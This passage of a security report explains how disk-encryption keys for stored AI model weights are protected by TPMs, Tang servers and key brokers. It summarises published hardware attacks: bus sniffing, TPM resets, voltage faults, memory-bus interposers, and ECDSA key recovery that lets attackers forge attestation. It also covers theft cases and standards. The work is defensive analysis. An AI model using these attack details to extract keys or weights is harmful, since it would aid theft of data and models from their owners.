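Most of this work targeted BitLocker, but *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets* (Wetzels, 2022) examined five Linux tools, including Clevis and systemd's unlocking program. None of them encrypted their traffic with the TPM, and only safeboot required a PIN by default. The systemd traffic contained the 256-bit secret that opens the keyslot, while the Clevis traffic contained the key that decrypts the passphrase in the LUKS2 token. An attacker who also has the disk can therefore recover the passphrase despite Clevis's extra layer of encryption.

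The attack is harder outside a laboratory. The contacts may be under the chip, beneath a fan or on the far side of the board, and a new revision of the same board may use a different bus. Wetzels wrote these warnings for security testers who have only minutes with a laptop and must leave it looking untouched, constraints that don't apply to a thief with a stolen server.

### Encrypting the traffic

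TPM 2.0 has a feature against such listeners, called parameter encryption. In simplified form, the processor and the TPM agree on a key like this:

```
processor picks a random value r
processor sends   Enc(TPM's public key, r)
both calculate    k = KDF(r, nonces)
TPM replies       Enc(k, unsealed secret)
```

KDF is a function that turns its inputs into a key, and the nonces are random numbers that both sides have exchanged. Someone who records all the traffic sees the encrypted r, but only the TPM has the private key that decrypts it. Without r, they can't calculate k, which they need to read the secret.

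An active device between the processor and the TPM can intercept the processor's request for the TPM's public key and reply with its own. The processor then encrypts the secret r with the device's key. The device reads r and passes messages on to the real TPM, so the boot looks normal. To prevent this, the processor has to verify that the key belongs to the real TPM. It could check the manufacturer's certificate, as a browser checks a website's, but Mohamad found no disk encryption tool that did so. He attributes this to the difficulty of making the check early in the boot.

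systemd-cryptenroll uses trust on first use instead, according to Mohamad. It accepts the TPM that it finds at enrolment and expects the same one afterwards. The server has to read the record of that TPM before its disk opens, so a thief could edit the record unless a signature or a measurement protects it.

Forgette's *TPM is not the holy way* confirmed that systemd 250 and Clevis 18 did not encrypt their traffic with the TPM. The later check in systemd exists to protect an encrypted session, which suggests that a passive listener no longer gets systemd's secret. Clevis users should assume that the key crosses the wires unencrypted unless they have confirmed that their version encrypts it.

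Encrypting the traffic also doesn't protect a secret if the attacker controls the processor that receives it. Forgette turned off Secure Boot on a test machine and started the owner's system inside a virtual machine connected to the real TPM. He could then read the virtual machine's memory. PCRs 1, 4, 8 and 9 changed in his test, so a policy on any of them would have kept the secret sealed, but systemd and Clevis don't bind to any of these by default.

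### Resetting the TPM separately from the server

A PCR is a reliable record only if nobody can reset it to zero while the machine runs. A discrete TPM has its own power supply and reset line, and someone who has opened the case can reach both. An attacker can therefore run his own system, reset only the TPM and extend the digests of a legitimate boot, which he can copy from an event log. The registers then hold the expected values, so the TPM releases the secret to him. Mohamad credits Kauer and Sparks with describing this attack independently in 2007. Binding the secret to more registers doesn't help, because the log contains the digests for all of them. Winter and Dietrich found a variant in which the machine restarts into the attacker's system while the TPM keeps the values from the legitimate boot.

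The researcher birb007 and a collaborator, Máté Kukri, reproduced the reset on a Dell desktop. On an AMD mainboard, the same signal also restarted the processor, so the simple version did not work. Interrupting the TPM's own connections would still work, and birb007 notes that this is easy with a plug-in TPM card.

Parameter encryption does not prevent this attack either, because the attacker's system can open its own encrypted session with the TPM. To protect the measurements, every program in the boot chain, starting with the first firmware instructions, would have to authenticate the TPM and use an encrypted session. systemd sends its measurements unencrypted.

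The reset also affects key brokers that rely on a discrete TPM, because the TPM signs a genuine quote that covers the replayed values and the broker's fresh nonce. The broker can still refuse a server whose record the owner has deleted, but it can't detect a technician who carries out this attack on a server that nobody has reported missing.

birb007 suggests measuring a value unique to each installation, so that the log of one machine is useless against another. This would help in a fleet of identical servers, though an attacker who extracts the value from the target could still replay it.

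#### A reset by sleep

Some machines cut the TPM's power in one of their sleep states, and the operating system is supposed to have the TPM save its registers first. In 2018, Han and colleagues found that on many TPM 2.0 machines an attacker's system could skip this step and, after waking, extend values of its choice into the registers. The TPM specification was ambiguous about what should happen when the step was skipped, and some vendors released firmware fixes.

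birb007's tests show that newer machines limit the damage. A sixth-generation Intel machine lost its register values with either kind of TPM. On a 13th-generation Intel machine with a firmware TPM, and on AMD machines with a discrete one, PCRs 1 to 7 held marker values after waking, so nobody could rebuild an honest boot in them. PCR 0 and PCRs 8 to 16 went back to zero. AMD's firmware TPMs kept all their values.

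birb007 points out that default disk encryption policies include at least one of the marked registers. systemd's signed policy is an exception, since by default it covers only PCR 11. birb007 didn't test systemd, but these values suggest that the markers would not protect a key sealed to PCR 11 alone. Adding PCR 7, for instance through pcrlock, should close this gap, though it doesn't stop a reset through the wires.

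birb007 also found that some Asus firmware measured nothing at all, although it claimed to support the feature. An owner can detect this by checking whether PCRs 0 to 7 are all zero on a running server.

#### Attacking the chip

An interposer, a device that sits between two components and can alter the data passing between them, can also attack software on the processor. Boone built one for TPMs and used it to send malformed replies to the software that communicates with the TPM. According to Mohamad, this work revealed 30 memory corruption flaws in open-source TPM drivers.

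Opening the chip takes far more effort. In 2010, Tarnovsky extracted keys from a tamper-resistant Infineon chip with a focused ion beam and microscopic needles, and two years later he demonstrated a similar attack on a TPM from STMicroelectronics. He needed months to work out the chip's design, but claimed that each further chip would take only a few hours. Mohamad considers this attack realistic for specialised laboratories and government agencies. For most data, attackers will have an easier method.

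Some attacks don't touch the chip. In 2020, Moghimi and colleagues reconstructed private signing keys from an STMicroelectronics TPM and Intel's firmware TPM by measuring tiny differences in how long signatures took. Both vendors fixed this with firmware updates.

### Faults in a TPM built into the processor

A firmware TPM has no exposed wires to the processor, and nobody can reset it without resetting the processor too, but it is vulnerable to attacks on the environment it runs in.

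Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) completely broke AMD's firmware TPM in *faulTPM*. This TPM stores its permanent data, including the keys that protect sealed blobs, in the mainboard's firmware chip, encrypted with keys derived from a secret inside the processor. The researchers briefly lowered the supply voltage while AMD's Secure Processor was checking the key used to verify its firmware. This made the processor accept firmware signed with their own key, which gave them what they needed to decrypt the TPM's data.

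They could then unseal any secret the TPM protected, whatever the PCR policy, because they were doing the TPM's calculations themselves. They confirmed this by decrypting a BitLocker disk. The equipment cost about $195, more than half of that for probes that avoided soldering. With practice, they needed two to three hours for a new device. They demonstrated the whole attack on a Lenovo laptop and two desktop processors, covering AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations.

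The secret in the processor never changes, so someone who extracts it once needs only a new copy of the firmware chip's contents to repeat the attack. The researchers made that copy in about 15 minutes. They point out that an attacker could do the slow part, extracting the secret, before the owner receives the machine, which is a reason for caution with second-hand hardware.

AMD can't repair existing processors with an update, because the faulty check is in permanent memory. Intel has added circuits to its security processor to detect such voltage faults.

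#### What a PIN is worth after the TPM has failed

An attacker with the TPM's decrypted data can guess the PIN on his own computer, where the TPM's limit on wrong guesses doesn't apply. For BitLocker, Jacob and colleagues estimate about 1,000 guesses a second, compared with one every ten minutes through an intact TPM. They treat a four-digit PIN as equivalent to only 2^9, or 512, possibilities, because people choose predictable numbers:

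```
broken TPM   512 / 1,000 per second   = about 0.5 seconds
intact TPM   512 × 10 minutes         = about 3.5 days
```

| PIN or password | Intact discrete TPM | Broken firmware TPM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 3.5 days | 0.5 seconds |
| 10 digits | 7.3 months | 33 seconds |
| 10 characters | 41 years | 34 minutes |
| 20 characters | 1.3 million years | 2.1 years |

BitLocker does this well only because it also uses the PIN to encrypt the key. In the version the researchers studied, systemd-cryptenroll used the PIN only to satisfy the TPM, so once they had decrypted the TPM's data, they would have had the keyslot's secret without guessing the PIN. They advised systemd's developers to make the PIN part of the keyslot's passphrase, and Mohamad expected systemd to adopt a similar approach. An owner who relies on a PIN with an AMD firmware TPM should check that their version of systemd includes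 this change, and should choose a long passphrase in any case.

### Reading the key from memory

After the disk is unlocked, the volume key stays in the server's memory, no matter how the server obtained it. Memory chips keep their contents for seconds to minutes after the power goes off, so an attacker can restart the server into a small program that copies what remains, or move the chips to another machine. Some devices plugged into expansion ports can also read memory directly, though modern systems use a component called the IOMMU to limit which memory each device can reach.

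The best general defence is for the processor to encrypt all memory. AMD and Intel offer this on some processors, as TSME and TME respectively. The operating system needs no changes, and Mohamad cites measurements of AMD's memory encryption showing little loss of speed for most workloads.

He also explains why unattended unlocking makes memory attacks easier. If a machine needs a passphrase, an attacker has to find it running and usually gets one attempt, since a failed attempt wipes the memory. If a TPM alone unlocks the disk, the attacker can switch the machine on and try again as often as they like. They may also be able to turn off memory encryption in the firmware settings first. A policy that includes PCR 1, which records firmware settings, should detect that change on machines where the register is stable.

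A thief who carries away a server that depends on Tang or a broker can't make these repeated attempts, because the server can no longer get its key, but someone who can restart the server in its own rack still can.

### Memory-bus attacks on the evidence that brokers accept

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on the memory encryption that confidential VMs rely on: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each attack uses an interposer placed between a memory module and its slot.

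The attacks share a root cause, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically:

```
ciphertext = Encrypt(memory key, physical address, data)
```

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the memory bus, so an observer who can't decrypt the data can still recognise that it was repeated.

That is enough to recover a signing key. To make a common kind of signature (ECDSA), a program picks a secret random number k and works through it in small pieces, using each piece to look up an entry in a table. If a piece has four bits, the table has 16 entries. The observer notes the ciphertext of each entry as the program fills the table, then sees which ones it reads, and so learns k piece by piece. The private key d follows from the signature's own formula:

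```
s = (h + r × d) / k   mod n
d = (s × k − h) / r   mod n
```

Here r and s are the two parts of the signature, h is the hash of the signed message and n is a public number. With n = 23, h = 3, r = 4, s = 22 and a leaked k of 7, the private key is (22 × 7 − 3) / 4 mod 23, which is 9. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) recovered a real attestation key this way from a single signing operation.

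| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the interposer does | Redirects addresses to read, alter or replay data | Records encrypted data | Records encrypted data |
| Published cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Protection affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program rather than a whole VM, and Intel still uses it to sign the evidence for TDX.

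Battering RAM, an attack built by KU Leuven researchers, requires only limited access to the mainboard, according to the university. Intel and AMD had responded to the group's 2024 attack with software checks. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the new interposer behaves normally while the server starts and turns malicious later, so a check at boot finds nothing wrong. The WireTap team extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

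TEE.fail extended the method to current servers. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the team built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reports that the attack takes three minutes and also requires compromising the operating system's kernel. The kernel requirement offers little protection to a model owner whose weights run on someone else's server, since the server's operator already controls the host's kernel.

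#### Forged evidence

Chuang and colleagues extracted the key from an Intel machine that attestation rated as fully up to date. They could use it to sign evidence for software that ran with no protection. This evidence passes all of a broker's checks, because the signature traces back to Intel and the forger can include the nonce, the expected measurements and a temporary key of his own. The broker then encrypts the model key to that temporary key.

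Requiring GPU evidence doesn't prevent this. The team presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Trustee's hash of the GPU evidence should fail in the same way, because it protects against a swap only if the processor's signature can be trusted.

The result for AMD was narrower. TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM on a Zen 5 server, although AMD had added a feature to Zen 5 that hides encrypted memory from the host's software. The paper doesn't report extracting AMD's own attestation key.

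*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) closes that gap for AMD's EPYC Milan processors with an attack that uses only software to extract a secret seed. AMD derives its attestation keys from that seed and the firmware version, so someone with the seed should be able to sign evidence that claims current firmware. A locked server room is therefore not enough for this generation, and a broker's operator who can't rule out such an attack should refuse evidence from these processors.

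#### Responses from vendors and operators

Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail didn't change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned. Chuang and colleagues report that AMD also considers such attacks out of scope, and that Intel considers a microcode fix (a software update for the processor) impossible.

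An older version of SGX, for desktop processors, resisted this class of attack by varying the encryption at every write. Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. The server version protects up to 1 TB of memory, compared with 512 MB for the desktop version. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026 and proposes that an organisation, as well as the manufacturer, should vouch for the organisation's machines.

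Chuang and colleagues describe two similar remedies, which several blockchain projects are adopting. One checks that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre, and the other admits only processors on a list of those known to be in secure places. If a broker uses such a list, a key stolen from any other processor is useless. The list doesn't protect against an interposer in a listed server, so a model owner still has to trust whoever guards the building.

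### From laptops to servers

Researchers demonstrated most of the TPM attacks above on laptops, tablets and desktops, so the attacks may not transfer fully to servers. That doubt doesn't apply to the memory-bus attacks, which researchers carried out on server processors.

Listening and resetting are probably easier on a server with a plug-in TPM module than on a laptop. The connector exposes the lines, as Kursawe's socket did in 2005, and a small interposer could fit between the module and the board without soldering. A plug-in module also weakens the protection against drive theft. A TPM can't detect which mainboard it is plugged into, so a thief who takes both the drive and the module could supply the expected measurements from another machine. None of the researchers tested this on a rack server, but it follows from how the reset attack works. An owner should therefore keep the chassis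 closed and sealed to protect the module.

faulTPM is less certain to transfer. The voltage attack behind it was first used against AMD's EPYC server processors, so the hardware weakness isn't limited to laptops. But Jacob and colleagues tested firmware TPMs only on Ryzen processors, and a server that uses a plug-in module doesn't keep its secrets in the firmware TPM.

They prefer a firmware TPM when only PCRs protect the key, because causing faults is harder than reading the wires. With a PIN, they prefer a discrete TPM, which still limits PIN guesses. Wetzels and birb007 also favour firmware TPMs against attacks on the wires. For an unattended server, a firmware TPM with voltage-fault protection is therefore the more sensible choice if the owner has one.

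### A PIN, or another secret from outside

Mohamad argues that nobody should let a TPM alone unlock a disk. birb007 reaches the same conclusion for discrete TPMs, calling a separate chip that is supposed to reflect the processor's state "fundamentally broken by design". Everything needed to open the disk is inside the machine, and the TPM's only information about the machine's state is the messages it receives. Whoever holds the hardware can send the same messages, or can start the server and look for the key in memory. The argument doesn't depend on any single flaw, and updates and stricter policies don't prevent these attacks.

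If the TPM also requires a PIN that isn't stored in the machine, a stolen server never unseals its key, so a thief can't read the key from the wires or the memory. A reset restores the PCRs but doesn't reveal the PIN, and the TPM still limits guesses. Jacob and colleagues rate a good passphrase without a TPM as safer than a TPM alone.

Operators object that someone has to type the PIN. With 100 servers and one security update a month, they would need 1,200 PIN entries a year, and a power cut at night would leave every server locked until someone arrived. Jacob and colleagues concede that this severely limits the use of discrete TPMs for server encryption. Wetzels observes that storing the PIN on the server for automatic entry doesn't help, because the stored PIN then needs protection too.

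Critics have shown that a TPM alone doesn't protect a stolen server from a capable thief. Their argument is a reason to keep a secret outside the machine, but a person doesn't have to type it. A Tang server can supply one share of the key while the TPM supplies the other, or a broker can hold the key. Either option gives an unattended server most of the protection a PIN would against a thief who takes the server away.

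Neither protects as well as a PIN against an attacker who works on the server in its rack, where it can still reach the network. He can read the TPM's share from the wires, or take the volume key from memory after a normal restart. Even a PIN only delays him if he can come back. Wetzels describes a small implant that stays on the mainboard and records the secret the next time somebody enters the PIN. Against this attacker, Wetzels recommends putting the TPM in a protected enclosure with a tamper switch that erases its secret and raises an alarm, so that the owner can revoke the server's credentials at once.

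## What is protected when a server with checkpoints is stolen or altered

People also disagree about which arrangement is enough for stored model weights. The OKD project, which develops the community edition of Red Hat's OpenShift, considers disk encryption with a TPM alone best suited to data centres and protected remote sites, and warns that it may not be sufficient in insecure places. Those who prefer Tang or a key broker want the weights to stay protected even if someone carries a server out of the building. A company whose weights run on someone else's servers may also want a broker because it doesn't trust the people who guard the building.

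### How much fits on one drive

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, so their size is simple arithmetic. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe a shift in AI data centres from 32-bit and 64-bit numbers to the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16, and increasingly to the 8-bit format FP8. For a model with a trillion parameters:

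| What the file holds | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in FP8 | 1 | 1 TB |
| Weights in FP16 or BF16 | 2 | 2 TB |
| BF16 weights with the training state | About 14 | About 14 TB |

The last row is for a checkpoint from which someone can resume training. With Adam, a common training method, this checkpoint often includes three extra four-byte numbers for each parameter. Even so, it fits on one drive, because manufacturers sell server drives of 30 TB and more.

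The research organisation RAND assumed in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that frontier models take up terabytes and will keep growing, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. This is a good argument about copying over a network. Copying 2 TB takes about four and a half hours at 1 Gbit/s, or 23 days if the hardware limits outgoing traffic to 1 MB a second. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary standard for protecting AI data centres from the most capable states, requires such a limit around the systems that hold the weights.

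The limit does not stop a thief from carrying a drive out of the building with all 2 TB on it at once. Protection of the weights then depends on whether the thief can get the key.

### Five cases under four arrangements

The table applies when each arrangement is set up sensibly. The TPM's policy covers the boot image, the Tang servers are in another locked room, and the combined arrangement requires both shares. The broker keeps a separate record for each server, and no recovery key is kept with the machine.

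| Case | TPM only | Tang only | TPM plus Tang | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive stolen | Locked: the TPM stayed behind | Locked, unless the thief can reach Tang | Locked even on the home network: the TPM's share is missing | Locked: a drive alone can't produce the server's quote |
| Whole server stolen | Open: the server unlocks itself | Locked away from the home network | Locked away from the home network: Tang's share is missing | Locked if the thief can't reach the broker or the operator has deleted the record |
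| Server altered and put back | Locked only if the policy covers the altered part | Open: Tang doesn't check the boot | Same as TPM only: the server can still reach Tang | Locked only if the reference values cover the altered part |
| Running server compromised | Open: the volume key is in memory | Open: cutting off Tang doesn't close the disk | Open: the server has already combined the shares | Open for checkpoints in use; others stay locked if the policy denies this server their keys |
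| Server retired | Locked if the TPM is gone; open if the buyer gets both | Locked, unless the buyer can reach Tang or gets its private key | Locked, unless the buyer gets the TPM and can also recover Tang's share | Locked once the operator deletes the record |

#### A stolen server that unlocks itself

If the disk key is protected by a TPM alone, a thief who steals the whole server can unlock the disk by powering the server on. OKD warns that the thief can then intercept the data. If the server starts its inference service automatically, the thief may be able to use the model without extracting any weights.

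OKD's warning also covers virtual machines with a virtual TPM. The host usually stores a virtual TPM's contents in a file, so someone who copies that file and the disk image has the equivalent of a whole stolen server without having removed any hardware.

#### A rack taken with its Tang server

Suppose a rack holds eight GPU servers and one of the site's three Tang servers, and thieves steal the whole rack. OKD's default policy requires only one Tang server to be available, so if the thieves reconnect the rack as it was and switch it on, the disks will unlock. Requiring the TPMs as well doesn't help, because they are in the same rack.

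The disks stay locked if the policy requires two of the three Tang servers and each has its own key. They also stay locked under the default policy if the stolen Tang server needs a passphrase to start. In either case, the owner should treat that server's private key as stolen and replace it for every client, including those in other racks. A broker in the same rack would be just as vulnerable if it started unattended.

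#### An altered server back in service

An intruder can sometimes alter a server without entering the building. Guo and Tomlinson describe the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor on the mainboard that lets administrators control a server remotely. It can change firmware settings, install firmware and control how the server boots. An intruder who takes over the BMC, or who rents the whole machine from a cloud provider, may be able to plant code in the server's firmware that survives reinstalling the operating system and replacing the drive.

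A policy must include PCR 0 to have a chance of detecting a change to the host firmware. A broker makes legitimate firmware updates easier to handle under that policy. Neither a TPM policy nor a broker normally covers the BMC's firmware, so an owner who rents out whole machines has to check it separately.

Intruders may want to change a checkpoint as well as read it. LUKS2 doesn't normally authenticate the data, so someone without the key can turn a 16-byte block into random data, which ruins eight BF16 weights, or restore an older version of the same block, but can't write weights of their own choosing. Someone who obtains the volume key, for example through an altered initrd, can replace the whole model with one that has a backdoor.

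None of the four arrangements detects an altered checkpoint. The owner can sign a hash of each checkpoint when the training run saves it, then check the signature and the hash before loading the file. The list of current checkpoints also needs a signature, because an old checkpoint with a valid signature would otherwise pass the check.

#### A node whose disk is open

Disk encryption protects data while the server is offline, according to *Encrypted server data*, part of an online security guide. While the server is running, any program with sufficient rights can read its checkpoints as ordinary files.

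The same guide claims that encryption also protects against a hosting company that restarts the server in single-user mode to reset the administrator's password. That's true if someone has to type a passphrase at each boot. With automatic unlocking, the protection depends on the policy, because people usually select single-user mode on the kernel command line. A GRUB server that seals its key to PCR 7 alone, or a server that relies on Tang alone, will unlock the disk and give the hosting company a root shell.

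Weights also remain in GPU memory. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody clears it properly after a job, the next customer on shared hardware may find remnants of the previous customer's data. Disk encryption does not prevent this.

Only the broker limits the damage here, because an intruder on a node can get only the checkpoints that the node's record covers.

### A missing node

Suppose node 23, one of 100 GPU servers, keeps local copies of three 2 TB checkpoints on a fast LUKS2 drive because reading them over the network takes longer. On Monday at 08:00, a technician finds the server missing from its rack. The monitoring system lost contact with it on Saturday at 23:40, so the thief has had it for more than 32 hours.

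The thief has 6 TB of encrypted checkpoints, the LUKS2 header, the TPM, everything on the unencrypted boot partition, and the BMC, which stores its password outside the encrypted disk. The volume key was in the server's memory but probably faded soon after he unplugged the server. If he unlocks the disk, he also gets the server's login keys and its credentials for the shared storage.

| What protected the local copies | What the thief can read | Which keys to revoke or rotate |
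|---|---|---|
| TPM only | Possibly all three checkpoints | None that would protect the drive |
| TPM plus Tang | Nothing, if he can't reach Tang | The Tang servers' keys, then rebind the other 99 nodes |
| Broker | Nothing, if the broker released no key after the theft | The node's record and the broker's copy of the disk key |

The owner should work in this order:

1. **Stop access.** Delete the node's record at the broker, block outside connections to Tang, and disable the node's credentials for storage and remote access. If other servers use the same BMC password, change it on all of them.
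2. **Read the logs.** Look for key requests after 23:40 on Saturday, and compare those in Tang's log with known restarts.
3. **List what was on the drive.** A register of every device that holds weights makes this quick. Without one, the owner may have to assume that the node had a copy of every checkpoint it could read.
4. **Destroy the keys that could still open the drive.** With Tang, this means finishing the key rotation and deleting the old private keys, including backups. With a broker, it means deleting the disk key. Either way, the owner should also delete the node's recovery key from the password safe, where people easily forget it.

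The owner can't recall the stolen drive or change what is on it. Re-encrypting his own copies of the three checkpoints under new keys helps against someone who has an old key but not the files, but it doesn't affect the thief's copies. The owner can protect those only by keeping the thief from ever getting a key to them. If the thief has already decrypted the weights, revoking keys doesn't help, and the owner should assume that someone else can run the model.

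A TPM alone seems a poor choice for a node with local checkpoints. If the node is stolen, the key that protects them goes with it, and the owner can't delete it. With Tang or a broker, the owner still controls a key needed to decrypt the checkpoints and can destroy it.

#### If the node held only wrapped keys

The owner has much less to do after the theft if node 23 read its checkpoints from shared storage straight into memory and kept only wrapped data keys on its drive. The thief doesn't have the checkpoint files and can't use the keys without the broker's wrapping key. The owner deletes the node's record and disables its storage credentials, but doesn't need to re-encrypt any checkpoints.

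This doesn't hold if the node's TPM had also sealed the wrapping key, or if an intruder had copied data keys from the running node before the theft. In either case, the owner has to re-encrypt the affected checkpoints before the thief gets access to the files.

A stolen node may also hold both the encrypted checkpoint files and their wrapped keys. The thief cannot decrypt the files as long as the wrapping key stays secret, which could be many years. The owner can rewrap the data keys under a new wrapping key and destroy the old one, which takes moments and makes the thief's wrapped keys useless. For complete protection, the owner would also re-encrypt his own three checkpoints under new data keys, which takes about 50 minutes at 2 GB a second, and then destroy the old data keys.

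### What happened in documented thefts

Reports of stolen servers and drives rarely mention encryption. According to Data Center Dynamics, four solid-state drives went missing from the software company SAP's data centre in Walldorf, Germany. An SAP employee bought one of them on eBay and found that it held personal records of more than 100 SAP employees. An investigation found that the drives were stolen from an unsecured building and that nobody physically checked people leaving the data centre. It was reportedly the fifth time in two years that drives had gone missing from SAP's European data centres.

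The buyer could read the records, which suggests the drive had no effective encryption, though an SAP employee might have had access to a key. SAP said it had no evidence that customer data or personal information had left the company on these drives, which is hard to reconcile with what the buyer found. Any of the four arrangements would have prevented an ordinary eBay buyer from reading the data.

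In 2008, HSBC lost a server in Hong Kong with transaction records for 159,000 accounts. Miller (2008), in *HSBC Server Stolen, With Customer Data*, reports that it disappeared during a branch renovation. The bank called the risk of a leak low because "multiple layers of security" protected the server, as quoted by Data Center Knowledge. The statement didn't mention encryption, and passwords alone wouldn't stop a thief from reading an unencrypted drive in another computer.

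Robbers took at least 20 servers from CI Host, which housed customers' machines, according to *Colocation providers reflect on robbery at CI Host*. A company lawyer hinted that insiders might have been involved. One customer, Nick Krapf, learned that his servers were gone only when he told CI Host he was coming for them. The account doesn't mention encryption either, but it shows that a response that depends on prompt notice can fail. An owner who houses servers in someone else's building should have his own alarm for a server that stops responding. In the meantime, Tang at a separate site or a broker that the thieves couldn't reach would keep the disks locked.

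Internet News' *Hard Lesson in Google Data Breach* describes a burglary at the offices of a company called Colt, in which burglars took desktop PCs holding the names, addresses and social security numbers of Google employees. Nothing on the PCs was encrypted, so the burglars could read the data by switching them on. A stolen server that needs only its TPM to unlock its disk will also unlock it when switched on, although the thief then has to get past the login.

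Other thieves wanted the equipment, and encryption doesn't prevent that loss. Data Center Knowledge reported that burglars in Iceland took 600 computers built for mining cryptocurrency, and that police arrested eleven people, including a security guard. Vodafone customers lost service after thieves stole switching equipment in Basingstoke, according to ITPro Today's *Data Center Theft KOs Vodafone Network update from March 2011* (2011). At a site that uses Tang or a broker, losing network equipment could also leave the remaining servers unable to unlock after a restart.

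Thieves now also target servers in transit. Fortune (2026) reports that recorded cargo thefts fell from 3,854 in 2024 to 3,594 in 2025, while the average loss per theft grew by more than a third, to almost $275,000. Verisk CargoNet, which tracks such thefts, told the magazine that components for AI infrastructure were increasingly attractive to thieves. Tom's Hardware doubts that thieves can easily sell specialised servers with traceable serial numbers. But they might sell the drives separately, as happened with SAP's drives.

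A new server normally carries no weights, so the danger is greater for machines that are sent back for repair or moved between sites. Before such a machine leaves, the owner should remove any keyslot that the TPM alone can open. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would cause more weights to be shipped physically, because it bars direct network connections between the isolated zones that hold them and requires encrypted physical media for large transfers. The recipient should get the key to those media through a separate channel.

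None of these accounts describes encryption keeping data from a thief, but they are weak evidence of how well it works because successful cases may never become public. Many US state laws don't require a company to notify anyone if the stolen data was encrypted and the thief didn't get the key.

The known leaks of leading AI models don't show whether sealing disk keys prevents theft. RAND counted at least one such leak by 2024, and arguably two, citing reports about models from Meta and Mistral. As far as is publicly known, people who had legitimately received the files passed them on. Disk encryption can't prevent that, because authorised users can read the decrypted files.

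### What guidance on weight security requires

RAND's 2024 report is now mostly of historical interest, but newer documents still use its scale of five security levels. Level 1 stops amateurs, and Level 5 is meant to stop a state that has made the theft a top priority. RAND based the report on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), the report proposed 167 measures and recommended decrypting weights only inside a verified enclave, a protected area of the processor. SecurityWeek describes the enclave as supplementing encryption of the weights in storage and in transit. Of the four arrangements, a broker comes closest to this recommendation, because it can check the enclave before releasing the key.

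The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is more specific about where to keep the key. Its safety and security chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. For unreleased weights, signatories commit to:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- encryption in transport and storage, as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security and the keys on a TPM
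- decryption only for legitimate use and only into memory that loses its contents without power
- attested confidential computing during use, as appropriate
- restricted physical access to data centres, with regular inspections.

A company could meet the commitment about keys with a TPM that unlocks the disk for anyone who switches the server on, because the wording covers where the key is stored but not the conditions for releasing it. The limits on physical access make theft less likely, but they don't help after a theft. It would be better if the code also required that the key be released only under a condition that a stolen server can't satisfy by itself.

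Thiergart and colleagues go further in the 2026 draft, which adds requirements to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The catalogue lists a TPM as one example of a hardware-protected key store. The draft calls for the store to be inside the AI accelerator, where the host computer can't read it. Users should be able to verify the accelerator's identity and firmware by attestation before sending it sensitive data. The accelerator should also detect tampering, and may respond by erasing its secrets.

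Customers can't yet buy all of this. The draft notes that commercial accelerators' threat models exclude physical attacks, and that memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a protected environment in the main processor. Researchers have broken this kind of protection with cheap interposers on the memory bus. The draft deliberately concentrates on measures that take years to prepare and leaves most ordinary controls to existing standards and later versions.

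The draft asks organisations to decide which operations need two people's approval, especially for the weights and the keys that protect them. This may conflict with unattended restarts. If every key release needed two people, a power cut at night would leave the whole cluster down until two people could approve the releases. A workable reading is that two people must approve any change to the broker's policy or reference values, while the broker handles each restart automatically.

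NIST's draft, published in July 2026, recommends a hardware root of trust such as a TPM, together with confidential computing. It leaves the building's physical security to a separate project, so it doesn't settle what should happen when a server is stolen. The agenda for a NIST workshop (2026) lists talks on other planned standards: a RAND standard for Level 3, the Level 5 draft and a framework for a data centre security standard. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends adapting a proven baseline until a standard for AI data centres exists.

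Two proposals would replace the ordinary server for the most valuable models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that today's protected environments weren't built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights, does all the computation internally and exposes only a few functions. A thief who stole the module couldn't easily copy the model, but could still run it if the module started for anyone, so the module would also need an external release condition. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities divided into strictly separate parts, with one-way data links. RAND says they could be built with proven technology, but accepts that fixed software and limited connectivity make them unsuitable for general use.

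It is much harder to find out what AI companies do now. Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief, among others, for contributions, but warn in their draft that this doesn't imply endorsement. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, gave a personal estimate that most frontier laboratories were finishing Level 2 or moving firmly into Level 3, with some perhaps starting on parts of Level 4. The speaker said such information was "not publicly stated anywhere".

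None of these documents identifies a laboratory that seals its disk keys to a TPM, binds them to Tang or releases checkpoint keys through a broker. They also don't disclose whether any laboratory keeps unwrapped keys or local copies of checkpoints on its GPU servers, which largely determines what a thief would get.
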